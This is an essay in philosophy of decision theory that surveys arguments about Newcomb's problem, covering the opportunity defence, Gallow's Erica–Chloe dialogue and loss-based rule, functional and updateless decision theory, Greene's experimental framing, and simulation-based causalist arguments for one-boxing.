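The opportunity defence sounds less convincing when the losers suffer pain instead of missing out on money. In *Newcomb University* (Elga 2019), a philosophy paper written as a play, Professor Causey keeps putting his finger into electrical outlets. Each outlet scans the brains of people nearby and predicts whether the person approaching will touch it. If it predicts a touch, it shocks her whether or not she touches it, but the shock is slightly worse if she doesn't. If it predicts no touch, it gives no shock, and it plays a pleasant melody if she touches it.

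Touching is better in both states, so Causey touches every outlet he passes. He always gets a shock and has never heard the melody. Children, cats and first-year students leave the outlets alone and are unharmed. Elga lists the replies open to a causalist. One, the opportunity defence, is that all the outcomes typically available to someone like Causey include a shock, so he was right to pick the milder one. Another is that Causey would benefit from becoming the kind of person who leaves outlets alone, but that this is no objection to CDT's advice about what to do in front of one.

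Many readers will feel that Causey is a fool whatever he says. In the second scene, Professor Evidentia gets ready to shock a visitor with a stun gun. Last week, a device predicted whether she would do this and, if it predicted that she would refrain, gave the visitor twenty shocks. Shocking the visitor today would be excellent evidence that the twenty shocks never happened. She seems at least as foolish as Causey, yet the two choices have the same structure, and Elga doubts that both are irrational. He suspects that the details mislead us in at least one of the cases. For instance, we may half believe that Causey's outlets are ordinary.

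### Did the two-boxer have an opportunity after all?

Ahmed attacks the defence by asking what it takes to have an opportunity. He uses a kind of example that Harry Frankfurt introduced in 1969, in a debate about free will, to argue against the principle that a person is responsible for doing something only if he could have done otherwise. In Frankfurt's example, Black wants Jones to perform a certain act and will force him to do it if Jones is about to decide against it. Jones decides to do it for his own reasons, so Black never interferes. Jones seems responsible for the act even though he had no alternative.

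Critics pointed out that Jones could still have *tried* to do something else. Later versions therefore let Black step in before Jones chooses, on seeing an early sign of the choice. Ahmed starts from a version of this type, about the 2008 US presidential election, and changes it in three steps:

1. A chip in Jones's brain watches for a pattern, N\*, that has to occur shortly before any decision to press the button for McCain. If N\* occurs, Black at once makes Jones choose Obama and vote for him. N\* never occurs, and Jones votes for Obama unprompted. Philosophers who use such cases typically say that Jones had no opportunity to vote for McCain.
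2. The chip only records N\*, and Black can't interfere. Jones now has an opportunity to vote for McCain.
3. If N\* occurs, Black leaves Jones alone but reprograms the voting machine, so that both buttons record a vote for Obama. Jones has no opportunity to record a vote for McCain, for the same reason as in case 1. He does have an opportunity to press McCain's button, for the same reason as in case 2.
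4. The machine pays out money instead of recording votes. Obama's button pays $1,000 and McCain's pays nothing, but if N\* occurs, Black makes both buttons pay an extra $1,000,000. Jones knows all this. N\* doesn't occur, and he presses Obama's button and gets $1,000.

Case 4 is a Newcomb problem in which pressing McCain's button amounts to one-boxing. CDT recommends Obama's button, which pays $1,000 more whether or not N\* has occurred. EDT recommends McCain's button if N\* precedes fewer than 99.9% of presses of Obama's button.

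Ahmed then argues that Jones had an opportunity to get the million. Black has seen to it that nobody presses McCain's button without getting $1,000,000, just as he saw to it in case 3 that nobody recorded a vote for McCain. So Jones had no opportunity to press that button and miss the million. But he did have an opportunity to press it. Write ◇p for "Jones has an opportunity to bring about an outcome in which p is true", and □p for "Jones has no opportunity to avoid p". Then the argument is:

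□(he presses McCain's button → he gets the million)

◇(he presses McCain's button)

Therefore, ◇(he gets the million).

The step is valid even in a very weak modal logic. If you can do one thing and can't do it without a second thing happening, you can get the second thing to happen. Ahmed claims to have shown only that the opportunity defence fails in case 4 *if* Jones lacks the opportunity to vote for McCain in case 1.

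A causalist might deny that Jones could have pressed McCain's button, since his brain never showed the necessary pattern. Ahmed replies that a person's own brain state doesn't take away his opportunities the way an outside controller does, and that Jones could have waited and pressed the button later. He also thinks the argument holds if N\* is not strictly necessary and only *almost* always comes before the decision to press McCain's button. He compares Jones to a prisoner behind a combination lock with 100 million settings. The prisoner might hit on the right combination, but nobody would say he has an opportunity to leave.

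The comparison with the lock is reasonable for a nearly perfect predictor, but not for one that is 90% reliable. One in ten one-boxers then ends up with nothing, and it would be odd to say that they had no opportunity to end up with nothing. Yet the argument from riches is supposed to work at any reliability above 50.05%. So even if Ahmed is right about case 4, the defence remains available in most of the Newcomb problems where one-boxers are richer.

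The causalist can also reject what Frankfurt's followers say about case 1. She can define an opportunity by what would have happened if the agent had chosen differently, holding fixed everything that his choice doesn't cause. In case 4, N\* hadn't occurred when Jones chose, so he would have got nothing by pressing McCain's button, and he had no opportunity to get the million. N\* hadn't occurred in case 1 either, but if Jones had chosen McCain there, the chip would have stayed inactive and his vote would have counted. On this definition, he had an opportunity to vote for McCain, and Black's precautions didn't remove it.

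Ahmed accepts that this reply is consistent. It is a real problem for a causalist who also relies on early-sign cases in the debate about free will. Other causalists can probably accept it, since CDT doesn't commit them to the usual description of those cases.

Ahmed then asks whether lacking an opportunity in this sense excuses anyone. In Frankfurt's original example, where Black waits for Jones to make up his mind, Jones lacks even this kind of opportunity to do otherwise, but he still seems responsible. Ahmed also borrows an example from William MacAskill in which the opaque box may contain a wish that would save a million terminally ill children, and the transparent box contains a stick of gum. Ahmed thinks it would be reasonable to blame someone who took both boxes.

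He may be right about the gum, but anyone even slightly unsure about CDT has an excellent reason to leave a stick of gum behind when so many lives might be at stake. The case therefore doesn't tell us much about what a person certain of CDT should do. More importantly, the causalist accepts responsibility for taking both boxes and says it was the right thing to do, rather than asking to be excused. She mentions the empty box to explain why she has less money than the one-boxers, who had nine times as many full boxes, and it hardly matters to that explanation whether "opportunity" is the right word.

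But causalists also need an argument for two-boxing, which this explanation of the wealth gap does not provide. The usual argument is that taking both boxes pays more in every state. Spencer and Wells, in *Why Take Both Boxes?*, reject the general principle behind that argument because they think it has counterexamples. They defend two-boxing with a different principle, which links rational choice to guidance and to doing what actually has the most value.

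## Comparing each agent with what it could itself have earned

In Gallow's dialogue, Erica, the one-boxer, compares different players' winnings. Chloe, the two-boxer, rejects this and ends up comparing what each player's choice earned with what that player's other option would have earned. It takes her four attempts to turn this into a workable test.

### Two acts in the same long run

Chloe starts from the formula for U. She imagines playing the game many times, with each state coming up as often as the probability she now assigns it. If she and Erica both face that mix of full and empty boxes, they have the same opportunities.

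But the mix depends on what she expects to do. If t is her probability of two-boxing, the box is full with probability 0.9 − 0.8t, a formula that Gallow wrote out only in a 2019 draft of the dialogue. Chloe decides to use the probabilities she will have once she has made her choice. To compare two acts on that basis, she defines

CER(A | B) = Σ P(K | B) · u(A, K), summed over all states K.

"CER" is short for "Chloe-expected return". To calculate it, take the mix of states one should expect in the long run if one does B, and work out what A would earn on average in that mix. When A and B are the same act, CER(A | A) is just V(A), the evidentialist's measure. In Newcomb's problem there are four values:

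| | Long run to expect if one takes one box (90% full) | Long run to expect if one takes both (10% full) |
|---|---|---|
| Average return of taking one box | $900,000 | $100,000 |
| Average return of taking both boxes | $901,000 | $101,000 |

In a choice between two acts, Erica's test is that A is irrational if and only if CER(not-A | not-A) > CER(A | A). She compares the $900,000 at the top left with the $101,000 at the bottom right and concludes that two-boxing is irrational. Chloe compares acts within a column. By her first test, A is irrational if and only if CER(not-A | A) > CER(A | A). A one-boxer could have averaged $1,000 more in her own long run by taking both boxes, and a two-boxer would have averaged $1,000 less in hers by taking one, so by this test one-boxing is irrational and two-boxing isn't.

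### The door game

Erica then reminds Chloe of another game. A player must open either a black door or a white door. The predictor has put $100 behind the door it expects her *not* to open and nothing behind the other, and its predictions are 80% reliable.

A player who opens the black door should expect the money to be behind the white one 80% of the time. So CER(black | black) is $20 and CER(white | black) is $80. By Chloe's first test, opening the black door is irrational. The game is symmetric, so opening the white door is irrational too. William Harper said in 1986 that there may be no rational choice in a game like this, but Chloe would rather avoid that conclusion. Erica, by contrast, can permit either door, because each averages $20 in its own long run.

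Chloe remembers that she wavered when she played this game. Whichever door she leaned towards, the other looked better, and she ended up in the middle, where the doors looked equally good. She therefore evaluates *strategies*, which may select each act with some probability. She calls a strategy irrational if another would earn more over the long run of games that she would expect if she followed the first.

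At first this seems to work. If she opens each door half the time, the money will be behind each door half the time, and every strategy seems to average $50 in that long run. No other strategy passes the test. If she opens the black door more than half the time, for instance, the money will be behind the white door more than half the time, so she would do better by always opening the white one.

Erica points out that the $50 figure is wrong and that Chloe's strategy averages $20. The predictor is right about 80% of Chloe's picks, so she finds the money only 20% of the time, no matter how she divides her picks between the doors. Chloe wonders whether the predictor might foresee her strategy but not each pick, which would be like a roll of the dice. Erica answers that the show banned real dice and coins, so whatever randomizes the picks is in Chloe's brain, and the predictor had scans of it.

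With the figure corrected, the fifty-fifty strategy also fails the test. The agent who follows it averages $20, but she would have averaged $50 in that same long run by always opening the white door. Every strategy is now irrational by this test.

### Why the players cannot both be predictable

The trouble is that two different strategies can't both be 80% predictable in one long run of the door game. Let b be the share of rounds in which a player opens the black door, and m the share in which the money is behind it. If the predictor is right about 80% of her picks of each colour, then

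m = 0.2b + 0.8(1 − b) = 0.8 − 0.6b.

So m determines b. When m is 0.5, b must also be 0.5. Someone who always opened the white door in that long run would find $100 behind it half the time, so the predictor would be right about her only half the time. Chloe's test therefore compares a player the predictor can predict with one it can't.

The same is true of Newcomb's problem. If 90% of the boxes are full over a long run, the predictor would be wrong about nine in ten of a two-boxer's choices. These errors don't matter there, because the second box adds $1,000 in every round, whatever the predictor expected. But in the door game, a player's winnings depend entirely on whether she picks the door with the money, so one can't give two players the same opportunities while keeping them equally predictable.

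Erica concludes that the attempt to equalise opportunities was confused from the start. Chloe first tries treating nobody as predictable, so in her third proposal she calculates each strategy's return as if the player's picks were independent of the money's location. For choices between two acts, this agrees with a version of CDT that Skyrms, Arntzenius and Joyce have defended, in which an agent deliberates until her probabilities for her own acts stop changing. The fifty-fifty strategy passes this test too. But Chloe knows that she is predictable, and Erica thinks it strange to judge her by earnings in a long run she will never face.

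They test the idea on a game with two envelopes. Envelope Y always contains $20. Envelope X contains $100 if the predictor expected the player to take Y, and nothing if it expected her to take X. Here the predictor is 90% reliable.

Chloe settles on a 7/8 probability of taking X. The predictor then expects Y in 0.1 × 7/8 + 0.9 × 1/8 = 20% of rounds, so X contains $20 on average, the same as Y. But when she takes X, it contains the $100 only one time in ten. She therefore averages 7/8 × $10 + 1/8 × $20 = $11.25, whereas every strategy would average $20 if her picks were independent of the predictions. Erica takes Y every time and gets $20.

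Chloe suggests that she did as well as anyone could have done in her own long run, but she then gives this claim up. It is false, since Y contains $20 in every long run and she could have taken it each time.

### Wealth created and wealth squandered

In the 2019 draft, Chloe realises that she has been making two different claims. The first is that she would have done better than Erica in Erica's long run. All three failed proposals developed this claim. The second is that Erica squandered some of the money in front of her. Chloe can keep the second claim without putting two players in the same long run.

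Her final proposal measures how much an act squanders by what she calls its *Chloe loss*:

CL(A) = CER(not-A | A) − CER(A | A).

The loss of an act A is what the alternative would have earned in the long run that goes with A, minus what A earns there. A negative loss means the act earned more than the alternative would have. An act is irrational if and only if the alternative has a smaller loss. Erica and Chloe now both compare each act in its own long run, but Erica uses the first column of figures below and Chloe uses the last.

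| | Average return | What the alternative would return | Squandered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem: take one box | $900,000 | $901,000 | $1,000 |
| Newcomb's problem: take both boxes | $101,000 | $100,000 | −$1,000 |
| Door game: open either door | $20 | $80 | $60 |
| Envelope game: take X | $10 | $20 | $10 |
| Envelope game: take Y | $20 | $90 | $70 |

In the door game, a player squanders $60 whichever door she opens. Chloe thinks unavoidable waste is forgivable, so she permits opening either door. Erica, however, could have avoided her waste in Newcomb's problem.

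One can also describe the rule in terms of earnings. In a state K, choosing A instead of the alternative adds u(A, K) − u(not-A, K). Its average over the long run that goes with A is CER(A | A) − CER(not-A | A), which is the loss with its sign reversed. So squandering least is the same as earning most, if "earning" means adding to what one would otherwise have had. On this view, the mark of a rational chooser is the wealth her choices create, which may be quite different from the wealth she ends up with.

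Erica asks why they shouldn't just look at how much money each of them has at the end. Chloe replies that nobody thinks Donald Trump is a wise investor merely because he is rich, since he inherited much of his money. Judging his investments requires knowing how rich he would have been if he had invested differently.

Erica then suggests measuring how much each player's fortune *changed*. Hers rose by $1,000,000 and Chloe's by only $1,000. Chloe answers with a variation in which the predictor pays the contents of the opaque box into the player's bank account the day before the choice. The player isn't allowed to check the account, and decides only whether to take the $1,000. Erica agrees that this game is the same in every relevant respect, and she would still leave the $1,000 behind. But her fortune wouldn't change when she chose, while Chloe's would rise by $1,000. A measure of earnings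 shouldn't depend on when the predictor makes the payment, so Chloe compares each player's fortune with what it would have been if that player had chosen differently.

The bank account is a good objection to the before-and-after measure but a weaker argument for Chloe's measure, because Erica could also compare a player's fortune with an alternative. Her alternative would be the fortune a player should expect on learning that she had taken both boxes. The difference is the pooled gap of $799,000, whether the money is in a box or in a bank.

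Erica says something close to this. She says she lost the thousand in order to get the million, because taking one box gives her a long run with a million in nine rounds out of ten. Chloe asks her to think about the first round. A choice made then can't influence later predictions, because if it could, they would no longer be repeating the original choice. The predictor could therefore have made all its predictions before the first round, so the money in Erica's long run was settled before she gave up her first $1,000. Neither persuades the other, and Erica still thinks she deserves credit for the millions because leaving the thousands behind was evidence that the millions were there.

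### Ten dollars instead of twenty

Chloe's rule has its strangest result in the envelope game. She must take X, which squanders $10, because Y squanders $70. She will average $10 a round, which is less than Erica's $20 and even less than the $11.25 Chloe averaged with the strategy she had just given up.

A footnote in the draft connects the two. In the envelope game, the act with the smaller loss is also the one Chloe is more likely to choose once her probabilities have settled. Her odds of 7 to 1 in favour of X are the ratio of the two losses, $70 to $10. Her final proposal replaces "usually take X" with "always take X" and costs her another $1.25 a round.

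Erica calls this silly and repeats her question about riches. A rule that leads people to choose $10 over $20 seems to have lost the connection between rationality and doing well that Chloe set out to find. Chloe gives the usual two-boxer's answer, that rationality doesn't always pay. Over a long run, someone who takes X has at most $20 available in each round, while someone who takes Y has $90, and Chloe gives no credit for the difference. She treats Newcomb's problem the same way and turns the taunt on one-boxers: "if you're so smart, why'd you lose so much money?" On average, a two-boxer has $101,000 available and takes all of it, while a one-boxer has $901,000 available and leaves $1,000 behind.

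So Gallow keeps a connection with the money a choice adds. This reply is more convincing for Newcomb's problem than for the envelopes. A two-boxer can say that nobody could have made more money from her boxes, but someone who takes X can't, because she would have averaged $10 more by taking Y in every round. X also doesn't pay more than Y in every state. It pays $80 more when it is full and $20 less when it is empty.

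Chloe can defend X by saying that Y looks worse once one has chosen it. In the 2019 draft, she points out that if she chooses Y, she should expect $100 to be waiting in X, and asks how it could be rational to ignore that. But this argument relies on the $70 she would have passed up in a long run that she doesn't expect to face if she takes X. A player who judged her choice only by what she could have earned in her own long run would regret taking X, though she would regret taking Y more.

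### Two kinds of news

Gallow, in *The Causal Decision Theorist's Guide to Managing the News* (2020), defends the same rule outside the dialogue and explains why a causalist may compare losses across different long runs. Causalists object to choosing an act because it would be good news. Gallow thinks they conflate two kinds of news. In his view, an agent should ignore news about what the world has already provided, such as a full box, but use news about how much the act would improve on that.

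His main example is a version of a case from Gibbard and Harper. A traveller must go to Aleppo or Damascus. Death is waiting in the city he predicted she would choose, and she will live only if she goes to the other one. The probability that she meets Death is 90% if she goes to Damascus and 60% if she goes to Aleppo. CDT favours Aleppo when she is less than 80% sure she will go there, and Damascus when she is more than 80% sure. So as soon as she firmly decides on either city, CDT favours the other. Gallow finds this disturbing because it is so predictable. She knew before deciding that choosing Aleppo would be evidence that Death was there, so she could have taken that into account from the start.

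Suppose surviving is worth 10 and dying 0. If she goes to Aleppo, that choice has a value of 4, and going to Damascus would have had a value of 6. If she goes to Damascus, that choice has a value of 1, and going to Aleppo would have had a value of 9. The loss is 2 for Aleppo and 8 for Damascus, so she should go to Aleppo, no matter how likely she thought she was to go there. EDT also recommends Aleppo, but because going there has a value of 4 and going to Damascus has a value of only 1.

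An evidentialist may ask why one kind of news should count if the other doesn't. A player has no more control over whether X contains $100 than over whether the opaque box contains $1,000,000. Gallow can answer that the player controls which envelope she takes, and that the contents determine how much difference her choice makes. That is a principled distinction, but someone who already thinks that all good news counts has little reason to adopt it.

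Some causalists object as well. In *Can It Be Irrational to Knowingly Choose the Best?*, Spencer (2023) argues that "graded ratifiability", the approach to which Gallow's rule belongs, conflicts with the platitude that an agent may always knowingly choose her best option. Suppose a perfect predictor puts $10 behind a black door if it expects the player to open that door, or $100 behind a white door if it expects her to open the white one, and puts nothing behind the other door. Gallow's rule makes opening the black door irrational, because in a long run of black-door choices each earns only $10 more than opening the white door would have, while in a long run of white-door choices each earns $100 more than opening the black door would have. Yet a player who knows that she will open the black door also knows that there is nothing behind the white one, so her choice is irrational by the rule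 even though she knowingly takes all the money there is. Gallow, in *It Can Be Irrational to Knowingly Choose the Best*, accepts that his side must reject the platitude, but argues that ordinary CDT and Spencer's own theory conflict with it too.

With three or more acts, each act has more than one alternative, so Gallow compares them in pairs. The resulting preferences can be circular, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. The philosopher David James Barnett, who has the same rule for two acts, accepts circular preferences. Gallow thinks they are irrational, so he gives priority to the preferences backed by the largest differences in loss and drops any weaker one that would complete a circle.

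Gallow's rule can favour an act that another act dominates. In a game he takes from Spencer and Wells, a player points at one of two boxes and gets what is in it. The predictor has put $100 in the box it didn't expect her to choose. It is always right about people who point with their left hand, but only half the time about people who use their right. Using the right hand costs a small fee, say $1. The player gets nothing if she points with her left hand and $49 on average if she points with her right. Whatever the predictor did, she would save $1 by pointing at the same box with her left hand. Gallow's rule still favours the right hand, because the reasons for using it are worth $98 in the relevant pairs and the reasons against it only $2.

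He thinks this verdict is correct, so he can't defend two-boxing just by saying that it pays more in every state. In Newcomb's problem, though, no stronger reason favors one-boxing, because any agent would get $1,000 more by taking both boxes than by taking one.

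## Comparing decision procedures across many problems

Gallow's Erica and Chloe disagree about how to score a choice. Other writers prefer to score the procedure that leads to it, by comparing how well people who follow different procedures do over many problems, including some in which someone predicts what they will do.

### Envying someone's choice

Yudkowsky (2008), an AI researcher, argues in *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality* that rational agents should win. In his version of Newcomb's problem, a superintelligence called Omega has predicted people's choices correctly on all 100 observed occasions. Everyone who took only the opaque box found a million dollars in it, and everyone who took both boxes found it empty. Yudkowsky thinks one should first look at which agents leave with the most money, and then use that to work out what makes a decision reasonable.

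Yudkowsky criticizes Joyce's reply that a two-boxer who wishes she were more like a one-boxer is only wishing for the one-boxer's options. He would accept such a reply if Omega rewarded people for their genes. But Omega pays anyone who takes one box, whatever reasoning led to it, so he thinks the two-boxer envies a choice she could have made herself. He says it would be odd for people who jump off a cliff to complain that those who refused had an unfair advantage. On his view, rational people never envy someone else's mere choices.

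A causalist can answer that the two-boxer envies the choice to one-box only together with the earlier prediction, since one-boxing in front of an empty box would earn her nothing. Leaving the $1,000 behind doesn't put a million dollars in the box, whereas refusing to jump off a cliff does keep people safe.

So Yudkowsky needs to explain why someone who makes the same choice as a one-boxer can also expect the same prediction. He admitted that the essay was not a decisive criticism of CDT, and said that his own theory would take a small book to explain. In a later post, *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, he summarized it as advice to choose as though one controlled the logical output of one's own computation.

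### Two calculators and one sum

*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) developed this advice into a full theory, FDT. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) presented FDT in a philosophy journal.

Two calculators on opposite sides of the world are both working out 6288 + 1048. Neither affects the other, but anyone who sees one display 7336 can be fairly sure what the other displays, because both are doing the same sum. When two physical systems compute the same function, Yudkowsky and Soares say that their behaviour *subjunctively depends* on that function. They count causal dependence as a special case, as when a scribe copies down a calculator's answer and would have written something else if the calculator had displayed something else. Coincidences don't count. If two calculators both happen to be pink, one would still have been pink if the other's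 owner had bought a green one.

A decision procedure is also a function that takes an agent's beliefs and goals and returns an act. A predictor with an accurate model of the agent works out in advance what that function returns. So when a follower of FDT considers taking both boxes, she imagines her procedure giving that answer both in her head today and in the predictor's model yesterday. She therefore calculates the same expected winnings for each choice as a follower of EDT would, and she takes one box.

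The 2008 essay lacked this explanation. An agent who one-boxes will usually find the box full, as other one-boxers do, because her choice and the prediction both depend on the same computation. She doesn't have to believe her choice sends a signal into the past.

Yudkowsky and Soares also answer the argument that two-boxing pays $1,000 more in each state. That comparison changes the act while holding the prediction fixed, which they liken to imagining that a working calculator displays 3159 although the correct answer is still 7336. In their view, dominance can't be used to choose between decision theories, because each theory defines the alternatives, and therefore dominance, differently. They prefer to judge by average payoffs. The calculator comparison works best for a perfect predictor. If the predictor is 90% reliable, a hundred out of a thousand two-boxers do find a full box, and it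 isn't absurd to ask what they would have received by taking only that box.

Unlike EDT, FDT disregards a correlation between an act and something that doesn't model the agent's decision procedure, such as the lesion in the smoking lesion problem. A follower of FDT therefore needs to know how a predictor works as well as how often it is right. Wells imagined a predictor that scans brains for a property most one-boxers have. If this property is only a symptom of being a one-boxer, and the predictor doesn't model how people decide, FDT seems to recommend taking both boxes. One-boxers would still get rich and FDT's followers would not, which an evidentialist could cite as an objection to FDT.

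It can be hard to tell what models the agent's procedure. Yudkowsky and Soares have no general method for discovering subjunctive dependence, and call this perhaps the largest open problem for FDT. A function also has its outputs by logical necessity, so if an agent's procedure returns "one box", she is imagining something logically impossible when she imagines it returning "both boxes". Yudkowsky and Soares regard this as a technical difficulty, because mathematicians reason comfortably about conjectures that may turn out to be contradictory. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, William MacAskill objects that without an account of subjunctive dependence, nobody can say what FDT recommends, even in Newcomb's problem.

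### Scoring a policy

One can also score a whole policy, which says in advance what to do in each situation an agent might meet. Wei Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, imagines being a decision algorithm that knows its own source code and has a record of all its memories and sensory data. A blogger called AlephNeil explains Dai's proposal in *What is Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory?*: choose the strategy with the greatest expected utility, using the probabilities one had before observing anything. In symbols, the score of a policy π is

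S(π) = Σ P(h | π) · u(h), summed over every way h that the game might go.

The probabilities depend on the policy because a predictor may react to what the policy says, even about situations that never arise.

Take the version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes that Yudkowsky and Soares discuss. The first box always holds $1,000. The predictor puts a million in the second if she expects the player, on seeing it full, to take only that box. If she is 90% reliable about this, the four possible policies score as follows:

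| If the second box is full | If the second box is empty | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Take only that box | Take both | 0.9 × $1,000,000 + 0.1 × $1,000 = $900,100 |
| Take only that box | Take only that box | 0.9 × $1,000,000 + 0.1 × $0 = $900,000 |
| Take both | Take both | 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000 |
| Take both | Take only that box | 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $0 = $100,100 |

CDT and EDT both recommend taking both boxes whether the second is full or empty, because a player who can see the contents gains $1,000 by doing so. The policy with the best score is to leave the $1,000 behind if and only if the second box is full. Fred did this in Gallow's dialogue when he left $1,000 next to his million. Erica the evidentialist thought he was wrong, but someone who scores policies will say he was right. With the full box in front of him, Fred would have earned $1,000 more by taking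 both, but players whose policy is to take both find a full box only one time in ten.

Yudkowsky and Soares also prefer to state FDT in terms of policies. For simplicity, their paper uses a version in which the agent chooses only what her procedure returns given what she has actually observed. As far as they can tell, this simplification matters only in some problems with several agents.

### Which problems count

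Which decision procedure does best depends on which problems are included in the comparison. Someone who always picks the option that comes first in the alphabet will do badly in most problems. But a reliable predictor could reward people who choose alphabetically and punish everyone else. Those people would then be the richest, but that wouldn't be a good reason to choose alphabetically in general.

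Yudkowsky and Soares therefore exclude problems that reward or punish people for how they reach their decisions. Informally, they call a problem *fair* if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on her behaviour in that problem. They allow predictions of that behaviour to affect the outcome, so Newcomb's problem is fair. A problem is unfair if a mind reader gives a million dollars to everyone who follows EDT, or pays people according to what they would do in some other problem. They say they haven't been able to construct an intuitively fair problem in which FDT does worse than a rival.

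FDT's defenders need a condition like this. In *functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong*, an online exchange, a critic points out that FDT's followers would be worse off if the government tortured everyone who thought FDT was right. A defender replies that you can invent a world like that for any theory.

A causalist may suspect that Yudkowsky and Soares chose a definition of fairness that suits FDT. She could instead call a problem fair only if the outcome depends on what the agent has actually done, not on what anybody expected the agent to do. Newcomb's problem would then be unfair, and CDT would do at least as well as its rivals in the remaining problems. She would see Newcomb's predictor as biased against causalists in much the same way as the other predictor is biased against people who don't choose alphabetically.

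Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the alphabetical predictor pays only people who think in a particular way, so picking the same option for a better reason earns nothing, while Newcomb's predictor pays anyone who predictably takes one box. They say it might be reasonable to claim that people have no control over which decision procedure they have, but much less reasonable to claim that they have no control over what they do. They also think it begs the question to say that Newcomb's predictor rewards irrationality, because the rationality of one-boxing is what is in dispute. Choosing alphabetically, by contrast, is known from its results elsewhere to be a bad rule.

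This shows that their line isn't arbitrary, but neither is the causalist's. She agrees that people have a say in what they do today, but denies that this gives them a say in what a predictor expected yesterday.

Nozick's original problem doesn't quite pass Yudkowsky and Soares's test for fairness. In a footnote, Nozick has the predictor leave the box empty if it expects the agent to decide by a random process such as tossing a coin. So someone who takes one box because a coin landed heads can expect less than someone who takes it after thinking. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a more serious difficulty, also in a footnote. Suppose someone keeps a copy of an agent who follows FDT, and punishes everyone who acts as the copy does. The outcome depends only on how people act, but the FDT agent always loses. Intuitively, one should compare her with a causalist who faces a copy of himself, but Yudkowsky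 and Soares don't know how to find such counterparts in general. Until they do, their claim that FDT wins in fair problems is about a class of problems that nobody has defined precisely.

### Testing a theory like a drug

Greene's *Success-First Decision Theories* (2018) treats decision theory as an experimental science that uses thought experiments. A drug researcher varies the treatment, controls for other influences and records who recovers, and a decision theorist does the same but records how well agents do. According to Greene, people disagree about Newcomb's problem because they disagree about what the treatment should be.

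Before running the experiment, one has to describe a situation in which the agent's beliefs are true. In Nozick's story, the agent is almost certain that the predictor will be right, but that doesn't imply that anybody gets rich. When philosophers say that one-boxers do better on average, they are assuming that the predictor is as reliable as the agent believes. Greene calls such a description an *idealized experimental resolution*. It is meant to remove the effects of false beliefs, just as a test of a flu treatment shouldn't count its failure to cure people who only think they have the flu.

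With a 90% reliable predictor, and half of all the boxes full in the first experiment, the results are:

| What varies | What the experimenter controls for | Average with one box | Average with both boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The act | Everything the act doesn't cause, including what is in the box | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| The act | Only what the act gives no evidence about | $900,000 | $101,000 |
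| The decision theory | Everything that adopting the theory doesn't cause | $900,000 | $101,000 |

A researcher could run the first experiment by sealing the boxes and then tossing a coin to decide which act each player performs. Assigning acts at random removes the correlation that made the one-boxers rich.

In the second experiment, the researcher preserves the correlation by letting people choose for themselves, then compares their winnings. Greene calls this experiment "nonstandard" because it doesn't aim to find a causal effect, though he doubts that this will trouble evidentialists.

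In the third experiment, the researcher assigns decision theories before the predictor examines the players. The theory a player receives then causally affects the prediction, which determines the money in the box. So a causalist about experiments can favour one-boxing if the treatment is a theory. The third experiment also favours taking one box when both boxes are transparent, whereas the other two favour taking both.

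Like Yudkowsky and Soares, Greene excludes cases in which the rewards depend essentially on which theory an agent follows. He says counting them would be like denying that a flu treatment works because someone poisoned all the patients who received it.

One could also assign a disposition or a plan, but then the timing matters. David Gauthier proposed that one should carry out a plan if following it maximized expected utility at some earlier time. As Greene points out, this favours one-boxing if the earlier time is before the prediction and two-boxing if it is after, and Gauthier doesn't specify the time. Edward McClennen's agents carry out resolutions they have made, so his approach doesn't help someone who first hears about the predictor after the boxes are sealed.

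Christopher Meacham avoids this problem by telling agents to follow the strategy they would have chosen with their initial beliefs, before any evidence. Greene objects that a causalist with no evidence wouldn't know whether the prediction had already been made. Let q be her probability that it is still to come. A strategy of one-boxing gains her an expected q × $800,000 from the fuller boxes and costs $1,000, so she should reject it if q is below 1/800. It would be strange for the rationality of one-boxing to depend on q, and it's hard to see how anyone could work out its value.

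Greene accepts that his causal approach has limits. If the predictor made its prediction before the agent was born, no theory she adopts can affect it. He says an experiment on such a case would test whatever produced the agent, not her own decision making.

A causalist can accept the results of all three experiments. If she could choose a theory before the predictor examined her, she would choose one that recommends one-boxing. But the third experiment starts at an earlier point than the one she is at when she faces the sealed boxes, and she thinks the first is more relevant to her choice. Greene prefers the third because he finds it odd for rationality to be a hindrance. Among people with the same goals, abilities, beliefs and luck, the most rational should do best. This idea is appealing, but Erica and Chloe could both accept it and still disagree about whether a full box is a matter of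 luck.

### Being the predictor's simulation

Some philosophers and computer scientists have suggested that CDT itself might recommend one-boxing. The predictor may predict an agent's choice by simulating her. If the simulation is good enough, she can't tell whether she is the real agent or the simulated one, and the simulated agent's choice causes the predictor to fill the box or leave it empty.

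Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, start with an agent who thinks she is equally likely to be the simulation or the real agent. If she is the simulation, taking one box is worth $1,000,000 more than taking both. If she is real, it is worth $1,000 less. Under CDT, the expected gain from one-boxing is therefore 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500. One-boxing remains better as long as she thinks the probability that she is the simulation is above about 0.1%. This assumes that the simulated agent cares how much money the real one gets.

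Cooper and colleagues model a fallible predictor, which is right 75% of the time, by supposing that it tosses a coin. After heads, it fills the box with probability 1/2. After tails, it simulates the agent and fills the box if the simulated agent takes one box. Views differ on how likely the agent should think it is that she is the simulation. On one view, finding herself in front of the boxes is no evidence about the coin, so tails still has a probability of 1/2 and she has a 1/4 chance of being simulated. On another view, *thirding*, she should give more weight to tails because it leads to two agents in her position, and her chance of being simulated is 1/3.

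A causalist who uses either number will one-box when the prize is a million dollars, but the two numbers can lead to different choices when the prize is smaller. Before the game, committing to one box is worthwhile if the prize exceeds $2,000, since it costs $1,000 and raises the chance of a full box from 25% to 75%. A causalist who uses 1/3 will one-box above the same threshold. One who uses 1/4 will one-box only above $3,000, so for prizes between $2,000 and $3,000 she rejects the policy she would have wanted to commit to. Cooper and colleagues therefore generalize thirding. They prove that, under certain conditions, the best policy is always one a causalist can adopt, though she may be able to adopt others too.

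An agent who may be a simulation thinks she determines either the act or the prediction, without knowing which. This differs from FDT, whose followers think one decision determines both.

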